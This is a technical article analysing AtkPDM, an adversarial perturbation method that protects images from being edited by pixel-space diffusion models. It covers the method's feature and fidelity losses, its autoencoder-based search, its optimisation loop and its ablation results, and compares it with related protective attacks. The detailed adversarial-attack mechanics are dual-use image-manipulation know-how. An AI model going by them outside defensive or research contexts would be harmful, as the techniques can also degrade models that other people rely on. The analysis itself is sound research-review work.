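The difference in means contributes 1 to the total of 2, and the difference in spread contributes the rest. In one dimension, the spread term is the squared difference between the standard deviations, here (1 − 2)² = 1. The best pairing in this example matches each a with b = 1 + 2a.

AtkPDM maximises W₂, not its square. For a single pair of noisy images, either choice gives the same step direction because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. Shih and colleagues also use the 2-Wasserstein distance in their fidelity loss, with features from an image classifier, to limit how visible the alteration is. The FID applies the same formula to whole sets of images.

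### What the distance leaves out

The 2-Wasserstein distance can capture more or less than a plain squared difference, depending on what the squared difference compares. A squared difference between average features misses any change in their spread. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the squared difference between the means is 0, while the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is 1. An attack that used only the means could not increase its objective by making the features more varied or more uniform, or by changing which channels tend to be active together.

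The squared difference between h and h′ at every position captures changes that the 2-Wasserstein distance misses. For example, a channel with the values 0, 0, 2 and 2 at four positions has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If the altered image changes the values to 1, 1, 1 and 1, the mean stays the same, the variance falls to 0, and both measures give 1. If it changes them to 2, 2, 0 and 0, the average squared difference is 4, but the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0 because the mean and variance have not changed.

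Pairing features by position is one possible pairing, and the closed form uses the pairing with the smallest average squared difference that the means and covariances allow. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance therefore never exceeds the average squared difference by position, so a large distance means the features have changed. But the attack may miss useful changes, such as moving a church tower from one side of the picture to the other, because they hardly affect the distance.

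Ignoring position also makes the comparison less sensitive to noise. The two images receive different noise, so their features can differ at individual positions even when the images are identical. Comparing overall statistics averages away some of this variation, which a position-by-position comparison would include in full. Shih and colleagues do not report testing the 2-Wasserstein distance against a plain squared difference, so it's unclear how much this helps.

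Other attacks use a Wasserstein distance for almost the opposite purpose, to limit how much they change the image. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) attacks image classifiers under a budget on the movement of pixel mass (roughly, brightness). Moving a bright spot across the picture uses much more of that budget than moving it by one pixel. This distance depends on position because it compares where brightness lies. AtkPDM's distance compares feature values, so it depends on position only if the method for estimating their means and covariances preserves position.

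The paper does not specify how to estimate them from the features of a single image. With an 8 × 8 grid and 512 channels, there are at least three reasonable ways:

| What counts as one sample | Number of samples | Numbers in each sample | Covariance | Changes that leave the distance at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All channels at one position | 64 | 512 | Singular | Rearranging the positions |
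| All positions in one channel | 512 | 64 | Usually invertible | Rearranging the channels |
| One value, with separate statistics for each channel | 64 per channel | 1 | One variance per channel | Rearranging the positions, even differently in each channel |

The first option is the most natural reading of a "feature distribution", but it conflicts with Shih and colleagues' assumption that the covariances are non-singular, meaning that the features vary at least a little in every direction. A covariance estimated from 64 samples can show variation in at most 63 of the 512 directions here.

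Despite this conflict, the closed form holds for singular covariances too, even though the appendix derivation uses matrix inverses, which singular matrices lack. However, the gradient of the matrix square root can become unstable or infinite, because the slope of a square root grows without limit as its argument approaches zero. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance fixes this but slightly changes the distance. The third option avoids the matrices altogether but ignores relationships between channels.

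### Where attacks on the training loss change the U-Net

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* attacks a pixel-space model by raising its training loss (the semantic loss), then measures the mean squared difference between the features of clean and altered images in each block of the U-Net at several timesteps. These measurements seem at first to count against targeting the middle block.

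The outputs of the downsampling and middle blocks hardly changed. Large differences appeared only in the second half of the U-Net, peaked partway through the upsampling blocks, and then shrank, so the final outputs for the clean and altered images were close together. Yang and colleagues suggest that the effect of the perturbation builds up from layer to layer until skip connections from the shallow layers, which they call residual connections, weaken it.

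Yang and colleagues concluded that the U-Net is extremely robust, and their related experiment on a latent model also suggests this. They bypassed the encoder, attacked the latent codes directly, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. Pictures decoded from the altered codes showed unexpected changes of style, but the fine-tuned model generated pictures that differed little from the decoded ones. The model had learned what the altered codes contained, much as it would have learned any other picture. Yang and colleagues describe both experiments as small-scale.

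These measurements do not contradict AtkPDM, because the two attacks have different goals. An attack on the training loss can succeed without affecting the middle block. It only has to make the predicted noise less accurate, and the skip connections give it a fine-grained way to do that. The small difference at the output is also compatible with a higher loss. In the earlier example of a 16/255 perturbation that the denoiser removes completely at timestep 500, the total error rises by about 260, or 0.0013 for each of the 196,608 values, while the noise itself has a variance of 1.

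The measurements leave two explanations for why the middle block changes so little. It may be hard to change with a small perturbation, in which case attacking it directly should also have little effect. Or it may be possible to change, but an attack on the training loss gains little by changing it. Shih and colleagues' success in disrupting edits favours the second explanation, although the two studies limited the perturbation differently. Yang and colleagues capped the change to each pixel, while AtkPDM limits visible change through the fidelity loss, which allows some pixels to change by more.

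The differences may also not be comparable across blocks, because features in different blocks can have very different scales and a mean squared difference grows with the scale. A small difference in the middle block could therefore be a sizeable change relative to the features there. Measuring each block under both attacks, with the same budget and with differences scaled to the normal variation in that block, would separate the two explanations much better.

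The differences peaked in the upsampling blocks but mostly disappeared before the output, so features that are easy to disturb are not necessarily useful targets. *Anti-Inpainting* avoids the choice by including every kind of block, though its loss might then rise mainly through feature changes that later layers cancel.

### What happens over a whole edit

Yang and colleagues followed the perturbation through the layers of the U-Net at each timestep. Shih and colleagues followed it across the steps of an edit. They ran the same denoising process on a clean image and an altered one, starting at timestep 500, and compared feature maps from the second-last block of the U-Net's upsampling half. The maps had a similar structure at first but grew less alike as denoising continued towards timestep 0.

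A difference can grow in this way because each reverse step starts from the previous step's result. Even if the two noise predictions are close at timestep 500, they produce slightly different images for the next step, and the predictions from those images can differ more. Outputs that nearly agree in a single pass through the network can therefore still lead to very different edits.

Shih and colleagues take the drift as a sign that attacking the middle block disrupts the whole denoising process. The drift is weak evidence for this because they show only one example, and the feature maps come from near the output, where a changed edit would show up whatever had caused it. Comparing it with the drift from an equally large random perturbation would show how much occurs without an attack. Maps from the middle block itself would show whether the change begins there.

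### An attack through the middle block of latent models

The attack by Xu and colleagues, called HAAD, also concentrates on the middle block, but it does not maximise a distance between features. It targets customisation, in which someone fine-tunes a latent model on a few pictures of a person or in an artist's style. HAAD goes through these steps repeatedly:

1. Compute the model's ordinary training loss on the altered image.
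2. Change the middle block's weights slightly to lower that loss, while keeping all other weights frozen.
3. Take one PGD step on the image to raise the loss.

The middle block's weights adapt to the altered image while the attack changes the image to defeat them. The aim is a perturbation that still works after someone fine-tunes the model. AtkPDM, by contrast, keeps the whole U-Net frozen, as SDEdit does.

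A second version, HAAD-KV, trains only the "key" and "value" weights in the middle block's cross-attention layer, which connects the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. These weights make up about 0.05% of the parameters that HAAD updates. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on celebrity faces and paintings, using two customisation methods. HAAD-KV had the best score in 10 of 12 comparisons and usually outperformed the full HAAD.

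HAAD's results fit the idea that the middle block matters for what a picture shows, but they are weak evidence about pixel-space models. HAAD still raises the training loss, and its gradient reaches the pixels through the latent model's vulnerable encoder, which may account for some of the attack's strength. HAAD-KV also depends on text prompts, which the DDPM checkpoints that Shih and colleagues attacked do not take.

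### Whether the feature loss makes the difference

Shih and colleagues describe pixel-space denoisers as robust to "pixel-level" perturbations but susceptible to "perceptual-level" ones. That result could come from AtkPDM's feature loss or from its search for the altered image through an autoencoder's latent code. They partly separated the two by combining the older semantic loss with the other components of AtkPDM.

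Searching through the latent code made the semantic-loss attack slightly stronger and its altered images much better. When Shih and colleagues also added the fidelity loss, the attack disrupted edits more than AtkPDM did, but the altered images became far worse. They suggest that differences in how they set up the constrained optimisation may be responsible.

The semantic loss can therefore disrupt a pixel-space model if the owner accepts conspicuous changes to the image. In these tests, the feature loss had a strong effect with less visible damage. The tests did not vary the block or replace the 2-Wasserstein distance, so they do not show whether this advantage depends on using the middle block, or whether a simpler distance between features would have worked as well.

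## Keeping the altered image close to the original

The feature loss is useful only if the owner can still publish the altered image, so the attack has to keep that image close to the original. AtkPDM does this with a fidelity loss, which limits how much an image classifier's features may change between the original and the altered version. Plain AtkPDM changes the pixels directly. Shih and colleagues also describe a version called AtkPDM+, which adds a pretrained autoencoder to restrict the kinds of change the attack can make.

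### Limits on pixels and limits on perception

A per-pixel limit of ±16/255 allows conspicuous grain and also rules out some changes that people would hardly notice. Brightening the whole picture by 20 levels exceeds the limit almost everywhere, and shifting the picture sideways by one pixel exceeds it along every sharp edge.

A perceptual budget instead limits an estimate of how different two images look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, designed attacks on image classifiers with such a budget, and their work partly inspired AtkPDM. They measure the change with a version of LPIPS:

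d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ ε

Here φ(x) is a list of a classifier network's activations at many layers. Laidlaw and colleagues first scale the activations at each position to length 1 and divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that neither strong activations nor large layers dominate. Unlike the original LPIPS, this version has no learned weights and takes a square root at the end, so its values can't be compared with the LPIPS scores in other studies.

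Clipping enforces a per-pixel budget exactly, but a limit that depends on a neural network has no such shortcut. One of their two attacks, Perceptual PGD, takes a step of fixed size as measured by d. It then brings the image back inside the limit with a form of Newton's method, which usually needs two or three rounds. The best step is approximately:

step ∝ (JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇L

J contains the derivatives of φ, which describe how strongly the classifier's features respond to each pixel. Two patterns can raise the attack's loss L equally fast even though one moves the features 10 times as far as the other. If they affect separate features, the formula makes the step along the less noticeable pattern 100 times as large. An ordinary PGD step doesn't account for how far each pattern moves the features.

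Their other attack replaces the limit with a penalty:

maximise over x′: L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by 10 whenever the resulting image is still outside the limit, up to 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether d matches what people see by collecting about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then judged whether the two images were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven kinds of attack, the share of altered images that people noticed correlated with the average distance (r = 0.94).

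The seven included both attacks that use d as their limit, so the result is some evidence against the worry that an attack could exploit visible changes that the measure misses. However, the correlation is between averages for groups of images, so a particular image within the limit may still look altered, especially to someone who has more than a second to look at it.

A perceptual limit also gives an attack more freedom. Laidlaw and colleagues set each attack's limit so that people found the changes about equally visible. One classifier they had hardened against attacks kept 45% accuracy against the per-pixel attack, but only 2.4% against the attack with the LPIPS penalty. These results are for classifiers, but they suggest that testing with a per-pixel budget can overstate a model's robustness to changes of a given visibility.

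### The fidelity loss

AtkPDM's constraint also uses a classifier's features:

L_fidelity = Σ_ℓ W₂(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(x′)) ≤ δ

Here φ_ℓ(x) denotes the features at layer ℓ of VGG16, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. W₂ is the same 2-Wasserstein distance between Gaussian summaries as in the feature loss, but the attack now has to keep it small. The two images are compared without added noise.

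The main difference from LPIPS is that the fidelity loss may ignore position. LPIPS compares the activations at each point in one image with those at the same point in the other. If the fidelity loss pools all positions when computing its means and covariances, it compares only the overall mix of features. Ignoring position in the feature loss may cause the attack to miss some useful changes, while ignoring it in a constraint may allow visible changes.

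An attack that starts from the original and moves in small steps is unlikely to move a whole church tower, but it could rearrange leaves or brickwork. Viewers might not notice such changes, so allowing them could be useful. But grain, blur and unnatural colours would change the mix of features and use up the budget.

The following comparison assumes tight limits and a fidelity loss that pools positions:

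| Change to the picture | ±16/255 per pixel | LPIPS limit | Fidelity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain of 16 levels on a clear sky | Allowed | Mostly forbidden | Mostly forbidden |
| Whole picture brighter by 20 levels | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
| Whole picture shifted by one pixel | Forbidden | Mostly allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves of a tree rearranged | Forbidden | Restricted | Mostly allowed |
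| Large object moved across the picture | Forbidden | Forbidden | Possibly allowed |

The formula for the fidelity loss also lacks the scaling that Laidlaw and colleagues apply to activations, so layers with large activations count for more, whether or not they match human perception better. Shih and colleagues list their step sizes but not the value of δ or the VGG16 layers they used, so anyone repeating the work has to choose both.

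Shih and colleagues also describe a final step that does not appear in their algorithm. After the optimisation, they isolate the main object, keep the alteration only there, and restore the original background. This makes the change less visible, but the victim model then receives a different image from the one the attack optimised. They do not report scores with and without this step.

### Searching through an autoencoder

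The fidelity loss limits the size of the change, while the autoencoder in AtkPDM+ limits its form. The attack searches for a latent code z instead of searching for pixel values:

1. Encode the original image once to get a starting value for z.
2. Decode z to get the current altered image, x′ = D(z).
3. Compute the feature loss and the fidelity loss on x′.
4. Pass their gradients back through the decoder and use them to change z.
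5. Repeat from step 2, then publish the last decoded image.

Step 4 uses the chain rule. If J_D contains the derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to z, the gradient for the latent code is:

∇_z L = J_Dᵀ ∇_{x′} L

The owner runs the autoencoder, which comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The editor's pixel-space model doesn't use it and receives only the finished pixels. Latent models are easy to attack because the editor's own encoder magnifies the perturbation, but AtkPDM+ can't exploit this weakness against a pixel-space model. In principle, the owner could use any good autoencoder, whichever pixel-space model the editor has.

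### Why decoded changes look more natural

The latent code of a 256 × 256 colour image has 4,096 numbers. A small change Δz to the code alters the image by J_D Δz, so the alteration is a combination of at most 4,096 independent patterns, one for every 48 pixel values. The gradient formula discards any part of the pixel gradient that the decoder cannot reproduce.

The decoder was trained to rebuild photographs from their codes, so most of its patterns resemble the differences between photographs. It can move an edge, deepen a shadow or change the texture of a wall much more easily than it can produce independent noise at every pixel. But the attacks on latent models showed that the decoder can also produce distorted, garish pictures when a latent code moves far enough, so AtkPDM+ still needs a constraint.

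Decoded changes may also survive the forward process better than fine grain. In the earlier simplified model, a good denoiser keeps more of a pattern the more that pattern varies across clean images. If every pattern has a length of 1, so that the noise affects them all equally, then at timestep 500 the denoiser would keep 0.09% of a pattern with a variance of 0.01, as fine grain might have, but 90% of one with a variance of 100, which is more like a broad change in shading.

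A change can survive without ruining the edit, though, because a picture with a slightly darker wall can still be good. The attack has to find changes that make the denoiser produce a different picture, and the autoencoder does not help find them.

### The link to manifold-preserving guidance

Shih and colleagues took the idea of using an autoencoder from *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024), a paper on improving images generated with guidance. Guidance steers a diffusion model towards a goal, such as matching a particular face, by repeatedly moving the image in the direction that lowers a loss.

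Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often picture that part as a thin surface, or manifold. A gradient step in pixel space usually moves the image off this surface. Because the denoiser has learned only from noisy versions of images on the surface, it may then work poorly, and the final picture may look wrong.

One version of their remedy, MPGD-Z, encodes the model's current estimate of the clean image, takes a gradient step on the latent code and decodes the result. AtkPDM+ does the same with the owner's image, but uses an attack loss instead of the guidance loss. He et al. proved that guidance through an autoencoder keeps the image on the surface if the surface is flat and the autoencoder rebuilds every realistic image perfectly. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) describes these assumptions as idealised, but He et al. also found a similar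 effect with a real, imperfect autoencoder.

He and colleagues, however, stay near the surface because the denoiser works best there, while an image owner wants the denoiser to fail. An autoencoder that keeps the altered image realistic also keeps it among the inputs the denoiser handles well. AtkPDM+ should therefore produce better-looking altered images but weaker attacks, unless the better survival of its changes makes up for the loss.

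Attacks on classifiers may not face the same conflict. In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept their altered images close to those that a diffusion model can generate. They reported a 16.7% improvement in LPIPS and better transfer to other classifiers. The classifiers they attacked were not trained to turn noisy inputs back into realistic images, so keeping the altered images realistic did not weaken the attack in the same way.

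### The ablation on church images

Shih and colleagues tested several combinations of losses, with and without the autoencoder, on a pixel-space model that generates churches. The table gives averages. High similarity is better for the altered image, and low similarity for the edit:

| Attack | Altered image: SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | Edit: SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | IA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
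| Semantic loss | 0.37 | 28.17 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 31.06 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Semantic loss, autoencoder | 0.80 | 29.78 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 30.43 | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Semantic loss, fidelity loss, autoencoder | 0.82 | 30.30 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 31.24 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Feature loss, fidelity loss (AtkPDM) | 0.75 | 28.22 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 29.61 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Feature loss, fidelity loss, autoencoder (AtkPDM+) | 0.81 | 28.64 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 30.05 | 0.33 | 0.81 |

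With the semantic loss, the autoencoder kept the altered image much closer to the original, lowering LPIPS from 0.73 to 0.17. The attack's effect on the edit stayed about the same. LPIPS for the edit fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, which is within the margin of error for 30 images, while SSIM fell from 0.89 to 0.82, indicating a stronger effect. Most of the visible damage from the pixel-based attack therefore did very little to disrupt the edit.

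With the feature loss, the autoencoder halved the LPIPS of the altered image, from 0.26 to 0.13, but the effect on the edit fell from 0.40 to 0.33. Shih and colleagues call this decrease negligible. It is more than four times the standard error, and the loss was larger on the other two models:

| Images | Altered image: LPIPS without autoencoder | With autoencoder | Edit: LPIPS without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
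|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Cats | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Faces | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

On cats, the autoencoder removed more than half of the effect on the edit, as expected if staying close to realistic images helps the denoiser. But the altered images also became much less conspicuous, so this result does not show whether the autoencoder is worth using. A fair test would adjust δ until the changes were equally visible in both versions and then compare the edits.

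In the results table, adding the fidelity loss to the semantic attack with the autoencoder improved the altered image's LPIPS from 0.17 to 0.13 and roughly halved the effect on the edit, from 0.15 to 0.08. In the main text, however, Shih and colleagues write that the fidelity loss drastically worsened the altered image, while the attack outperformed their own attack, AtkPDM. This is probably a mistake, because their appendix also describes the fidelity loss and the autoencoder as improving the altered images. The main-text sentence is the only support for the claim that the semantic loss can beat AtkPDM but only with conspicuous changes, so that claim should be dropped.

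The corrected reading strengthens the case for the feature loss. With both the fidelity loss and the autoencoder, the semantic and feature attacks produced altered images with the same LPIPS (0.13) and almost the same SSIM. But the feature loss changed the edit about four times as much (LPIPS of 0.33 versus 0.08). The table omits the feature loss without the fidelity loss, so it can't show how much the constraint contributes to AtkPDM.

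The PSNR scores are hard to believe. In a separate test on latent models, AtkPDM produced edits of churches with an SSIM of 0.14 and an IA-Score of 0.47, which indicate very different pictures. But the PSNR was 27.96 decibels, which would mean a typical pixel value differed by only about 10 levels. One possible cause is a program that stores squared differences as 8-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 255. For unrelated pictures, that error would give about 27.9 decibels. This is only a guess, because Shih and colleagues do not describe the calculation. SSIM and LPIPS are safer to rely on here.

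LPIPS is biased toward attacks that limit the fidelity loss, because both measures compare classifier features. On the three pixel-space models, SSIM also improved with the autoencoder, so the LPIPS gain was not merely a result of this overlap. On latent models, the two scores disagreed. For churches, the autoencoder improved the altered image's LPIPS from 0.24 to 0.20 but lowered its SSIM from 0.82 to 0.61.

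### What decoding costs

Encoding and decoding a photograph with an autoencoder changes fine detail such as lettering, hair and distant faces, even when the latent code is unchanged. AtkPDM+ therefore starts from an image that already differs from the original, and this difference uses up part of the perturbation budget.

One autoencoder in *Diffusion Autoencoders are Scalable Image Tokenizers* (2025) reconstructed images with a PSNR of 24.1 decibels, an SSIM of 0.71 and an LPIPS of 0.10. An attack that changes every pixel value by the full ±16/255 it is allowed gives about the same PSNR. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a different autoencoder, whose error may be larger or smaller.

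The cat pictures altered by AtkPDM+ had an average LPIPS of 0.09 in total, so decoding alone probably accounted for no more than that. Decoding might also change the edits, which would make the attack look stronger than it is, but it is unlikely to explain much of the 0.33 for AtkPDM+. In the church test with the semantic loss, the fidelity loss and the autoencoder, the edits changed by an LPIPS of only 0.08 in total.

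Shih and colleagues do not report scores for images that were encoded and decoded without an attack, or for edits of those images. This obvious control would separate the effect of the autoencoder from that of the attack. An owner could also use it to identify unsuitable pictures in advance, such as those with small text.

### Latent Diffusion Shield

*Latent Diffusion Shield*, by Phan, Huang and colleagues, also searches for a protective change in latent space but controls the size of that change differently. It protects images against customisation of latent models such as Stable Diffusion. Its "PDM" stands for personalised diffusion model, so its results for "PDMs" do not concern pixel-space models.

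Their attack adds a change δ_z to the latent code, decodes the result and clips every pixel value to within 8/255 of the original:

x′ = clip(D(z + δ_z))

It then encodes x′ again and tries to maximise this sum:

‖Enc(x′) − z‖² + β ‖U(Enc(x′)) − U(z)‖²

U is the denoiser's response to a latent code, and β is 1 in the experiments. The first term pushes the new latent code away from the original one, and the second pushes the denoiser's response away from its original response. Here the autoencoder is part of the attacked model, and the attack aims partly to fool its encoder, whereas in AtkPDM+ the autoencoder only helps to shape the image.

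Unlike AtkPDM+, clipping after decoding guarantees that no pixel differs from the original by more than 8 levels. But the clipped image is no longer exactly one the decoder would produce. Where the autoencoder reconstructs fine detail poorly, clipping determines the final pixel values, so the image may lose some of its natural appearance.

Phan and colleagues report much stronger protection than earlier attacks. They measured the FID between images generated from protected and unprotected photographs of celebrity faces. With the customisation method Custom Diffusion, the FID was 152 for their attack and about 92 for both PhotoGuard and AdvDM. With textual inversion, it was 261 for their attack, 116 for PhotoGuard and 125 for AdvDM.

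Phan and colleagues credit the latent search for the improvement, arguing that changes made directly to pixels lose strength when the encoder compresses the image. This is hard to reconcile with measurements by Xue and colleagues, in which the encoder magnified such changes by up to about ten times. The attack also uses a different loss from PhotoGuard and AdvDM, and Phan and colleagues did not test that loss with a search over pixels. The improvement may therefore have little to do with latent space.

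The evidence about appearance is weaker still. Phan and colleagues judged from example pictures that their changes were about as visible as those of earlier methods, and they report no SSIM or LPIPS scores for the altered images. Their results therefore do not show that searching in latent space makes a perturbation less visible.

Phan and colleagues also trained a small network to produce the altered latent code in one pass, which cut the time per image from 57 seconds to 0.13 seconds with little loss of protection. An owner could in principle train a similar network with AtkPDM's feature loss, but Phan and colleagues tested theirs only against latent models.

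## Running the optimisation in alternating stages

The owner wants a high feature loss, which usually requires large changes to the image, but must keep the fidelity loss within the budget δ, which limits those changes. AtkPDM takes one large step to increase the feature loss, then adjusts the image until the fidelity loss is back within the budget, and repeats this cycle about 300 times.

### The loop

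Plain AtkPDM starts from the original image, x′ = x. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random timestep t and separate noise for the two images, and compute the feature loss.
2. Take one signed step to raise it: x′ ← x′ + γ_attack · sign(∇L_feature)
3. Compute the fidelity loss. While it exceeds δ, keep taking ordinary gradient steps to lower it: x′ ← x′ − γ_fidelity · ∇L_fidelity
4. Go back to step 1, unless the feature loss has stopped improving.

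AtkPDM+ runs the same loop but applies both kinds of step to the latent code z. The fidelity loss compares images, so AtkPDM+ must decode z after every fidelity step as well as at the start of each round.

Unlike the signed attack step, a fidelity step moves each value in proportion to its gradient, so it mostly changes the values that most affect the picture's appearance. The fidelity stage doesn't use the denoiser, so its steps need less computation, but nothing prevents them from undoing the attack's progress.

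### From the constraint to two stages

To derive the loop, Shih and colleagues start from the constrained problem and move the constraint into the objective, with a weight λ. This is a Lagrangian relaxation. Written as a quantity to minimise, with the sign of the penalty corrected, it is:

F(x′) = −L_feature(x′) + λ · max(0, L_fidelity(x′) − δ)

Shih and colleagues then split each round in two, holding one term constant while minimising the other:

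attack stage: minimise −L_feature(x′)

fidelity stage: minimise λ · max(0, L_fidelity(x′) − δ)

The attack stage has no penalty to keep the image close to the original, so Shih and colleagues take a single step of the fast gradient sign method (a PGD step without the projection) rather than solving the stage fully. The fidelity stage uses gradient descent. The penalty's gradient is λ · ∇L_fidelity outside the budget and zero inside it, so the steps stop once the image is within the budget. Since λ only scales these steps, Shih and colleagues absorb it into the step size γ_fidelity, and λ does not appear separately in the algorithm.

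The derivation is loose. Alternating optimisation normally changes different variables in each stage, but here both stages change the same image, so the fidelity stage can undo the attack. The loop also need not converge to the best image within the budget. If the budget limits the attack, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction at that image. The loop instead converges where the fidelity steps cancel the signed attack step. Taking the sign changes that step's direction, so the two gradients need not align there.

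A single weighted sum would be simpler, but λ would have to balance distances between U-Net features against distances between VGG16 features. These distances have unrelated scales, and the right balance could differ from image to image. The penalty attack by Laidlaw and colleagues has to try several values of λ for this reason. With alternating stages, the owner sets δ directly.

The other drawback is that a signed step on the sum moves a pixel by the full amount even when the two losses nearly balance. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the feature loss at a rate of 0.003 and the fidelity loss at a rate of 0.002. With λ = 1, the combined slope is +0.001 and the pixel takes a full step up. With λ = 2, it is −0.001 and the pixel takes a full step down. Shih and colleagues do not report a comparison with a weighted sum, so how much the alternation helps in practice is unknown.

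### One round in numbers

Shih and colleagues used different step sizes for each model:

| Images | Attack step γ_attack | Fidelity step γ_fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | 100/255 (0.392) | 40/255 (0.157) |
| Cats | 100/255 (0.392) | 5/255 (0.020) |
| Faces | 50/255 (0.196) | 35/255 (0.137) |

A small example with the church settings shows what each stage does. Take just two numbers from the latent code, and suppose that a change to the first is four times as noticeable as an equal change to the second. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be their changes from the original, and let the fidelity loss be √(Δ₁² + (Δ₂/4)²), with a budget of 0.15. The gradient of the feature loss is positive for the first number and negative for the second:

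| Point in the round | Δ₁ (conspicuous) | Δ₂ (faint) | Fidelity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the attack step | +0.392 | −0.392 | 0.404 |
| After one fidelity step | +0.240 | −0.383 | 0.258 |
| After two fidelity steps | +0.094 | −0.368 | 0.132 |

In the first fidelity step, the gradient for Δ₁ is 0.392 / 0.404 = 0.970, so Δ₁ falls by 0.157 × 0.970 = 0.152. The gradient for Δ₂ is only −0.061, so Δ₂ barely moves. After two steps the loss is within the budget and the round ends. The fidelity stage has removed 76% of Δ₁, the conspicuous change, but only 6% of Δ₂, the faint one.

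The attack step therefore sets the direction of change for every value, and the fidelity stage determines how much of each change remains, which makes such a large attack step workable. In ordinary PGD, with a step of 2 levels and a budget of 16, the projection changes little.

### Pixels or latent codes

It is unclear whether the published step sizes apply to pixels or to latent codes, because both versions of the algorithm use the same symbols and only one pair of values is given per model. Dividing by 255 is the usual notation for pixels, but a step of 100/255 would be very large there. It would move every pixel value by 100 of the 255 levels if values run from 0 to 1, or by 50 if they run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models. A single step would cover the picture in heavy coloured grain, with a PSNR of about 8 decibels in the first case and 14 in the second.

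The same step of 0.392 is much milder on a latent code. Stable Diffusion multiplies its raw codes by about 0.18 to give them a standard deviation near 1. The step is about two fifths of a standard deviation for the scaled codes, but only 7% of one for the raw codes. Someone repeating AtkPDM+ has to choose between raw and scaled codes, and the choice changes the effective step by a factor of more than five.

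A very large step in pixel space can also fail to raise the feature loss as intended. The gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes around the current image, and it may be a poor guide to the loss at an image 50 or 100 levels away. The fidelity stage then starts from a badly damaged image, and the damage that remains afterwards depends heavily on which kinds of damage VGG16 responds to.

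The two steps also scale differently. A signed attack step on a code of 4,096 numbers has a length of 0.392 × √4096, or about 25, while a fidelity step is 0.157 times as long as the gradient. If that gradient had a length of 10 and always pointed directly opposite the attack step, undoing the attack step would take 16 fidelity steps. It would take 128 with the cat settings and 111 with the church settings on 196,608 pixel values.

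Adding another VGG16 layer to the fidelity loss would usually make the loss's gradient larger, and so make every fidelity step larger, without changing the attack step. The published values of γ_fidelity are therefore only a rough guide without the list of layers, and anyone using different layers will probably need to retune γ_fidelity.

### One timestep at a time

PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack was computationally demanding because it differentiated through a complete edit. An SDEdit edit from timestep 500 that takes every reverse step runs the U-Net 500 times, so a 300-step attack would need 150,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

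AtkPDM avoids this because the forward formula directly produces a noisy image at any timestep. Each round runs the U-Net only as far as the middle block, once for the original image and once for the altered one, and sends gradients back only through the altered image's pass. Over 300 rounds, the attack needs 600 partial forward passes and 300 partial backward passes. Even with a faster sampler that takes 50 reverse steps, the end-to-end attack would need 15,000 passes in each direction.

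Shih and colleagues chose 300 rounds by experiment, as a compromise between attack strength, the quality of the altered image and speed. They report that 300 rounds took about 300 seconds per image on one Nvidia V100 graphics card and used about 24 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 gigabytes, so only the larger version has enough.

Sampling single timesteps can optimise the attack on inputs that never occur in a real edit. In a real edit, only the first reverse step receives the altered image plus fresh noise. Every later step receives the output of the earlier steps, which may already look quite different if the attack is working. For example, the loss at timestep 100 measures the denoiser's response to a lightly noised copy of x′, which never occurs in an edit starting at timestep 500.

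This may explain an experiment in which Shih and colleagues kept the timestep fixed throughout each attack. They tried values from 0 to 999 and edited the attacked images from timestep 500. Attacks at 400 to 500 disrupted the edits most, which they interpret as a sign that diffusion models are more vulnerable at some timesteps than at others. But the edits also began at 500, so the attack may have worked best when its noisy images matched the ones the editor's model would receive. Attacks at 600 and above targeted timesteps that the edits never reached.

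Repeating the experiment with edits that start at timesteps 300 and 700 would distinguish between the two explanations. If the best timestep for the attack moved with the edit's starting timestep, matching the two would matter more than any special weakness at timesteps 400 to 500. The published evidence is a set of example pictures, without scores.

For their main results, Shih and colleagues drew timesteps uniformly from 0 to 500, so only about 60 of the 300 rounds fell between 400 and 500. Drawing more timesteps from that range might make the attack faster, but the owner doesn't know which timestep the editor will start from.

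### Gaps and contradictions in the published method

Anyone repeating AtkPDM has to reconcile several versions of it. The early draft by Shih and colleagues contradicts itself in places, and the later version corrects only some of the problems:

| Detail | Early draft | Later version | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise for the two images | Same in the text, separate in the algorithm | Separate in both | Separate |
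| Penalty in the appendix | Positive inside the budget, zero outside | Unchanged | Zero inside, positive outside |
| Where the alteration stays | Main object in the text, whole image in the algorithm | Whole image | Whole image |
| Range of timesteps | 0 to 1000 in the algorithm, 0 to 500 in the appendix | Unchanged | 0 to 500 |
| Feature loss during the attack | Falls (defined as minus the distance) | Described as falling, but defined as the distance | The distance should rise |

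Separate noise matters most for plain AtkPDM, which starts from the original image and would otherwise have no direction for its first attack step. AtkPDM+ would not have this problem, because decoding already changes the image slightly.

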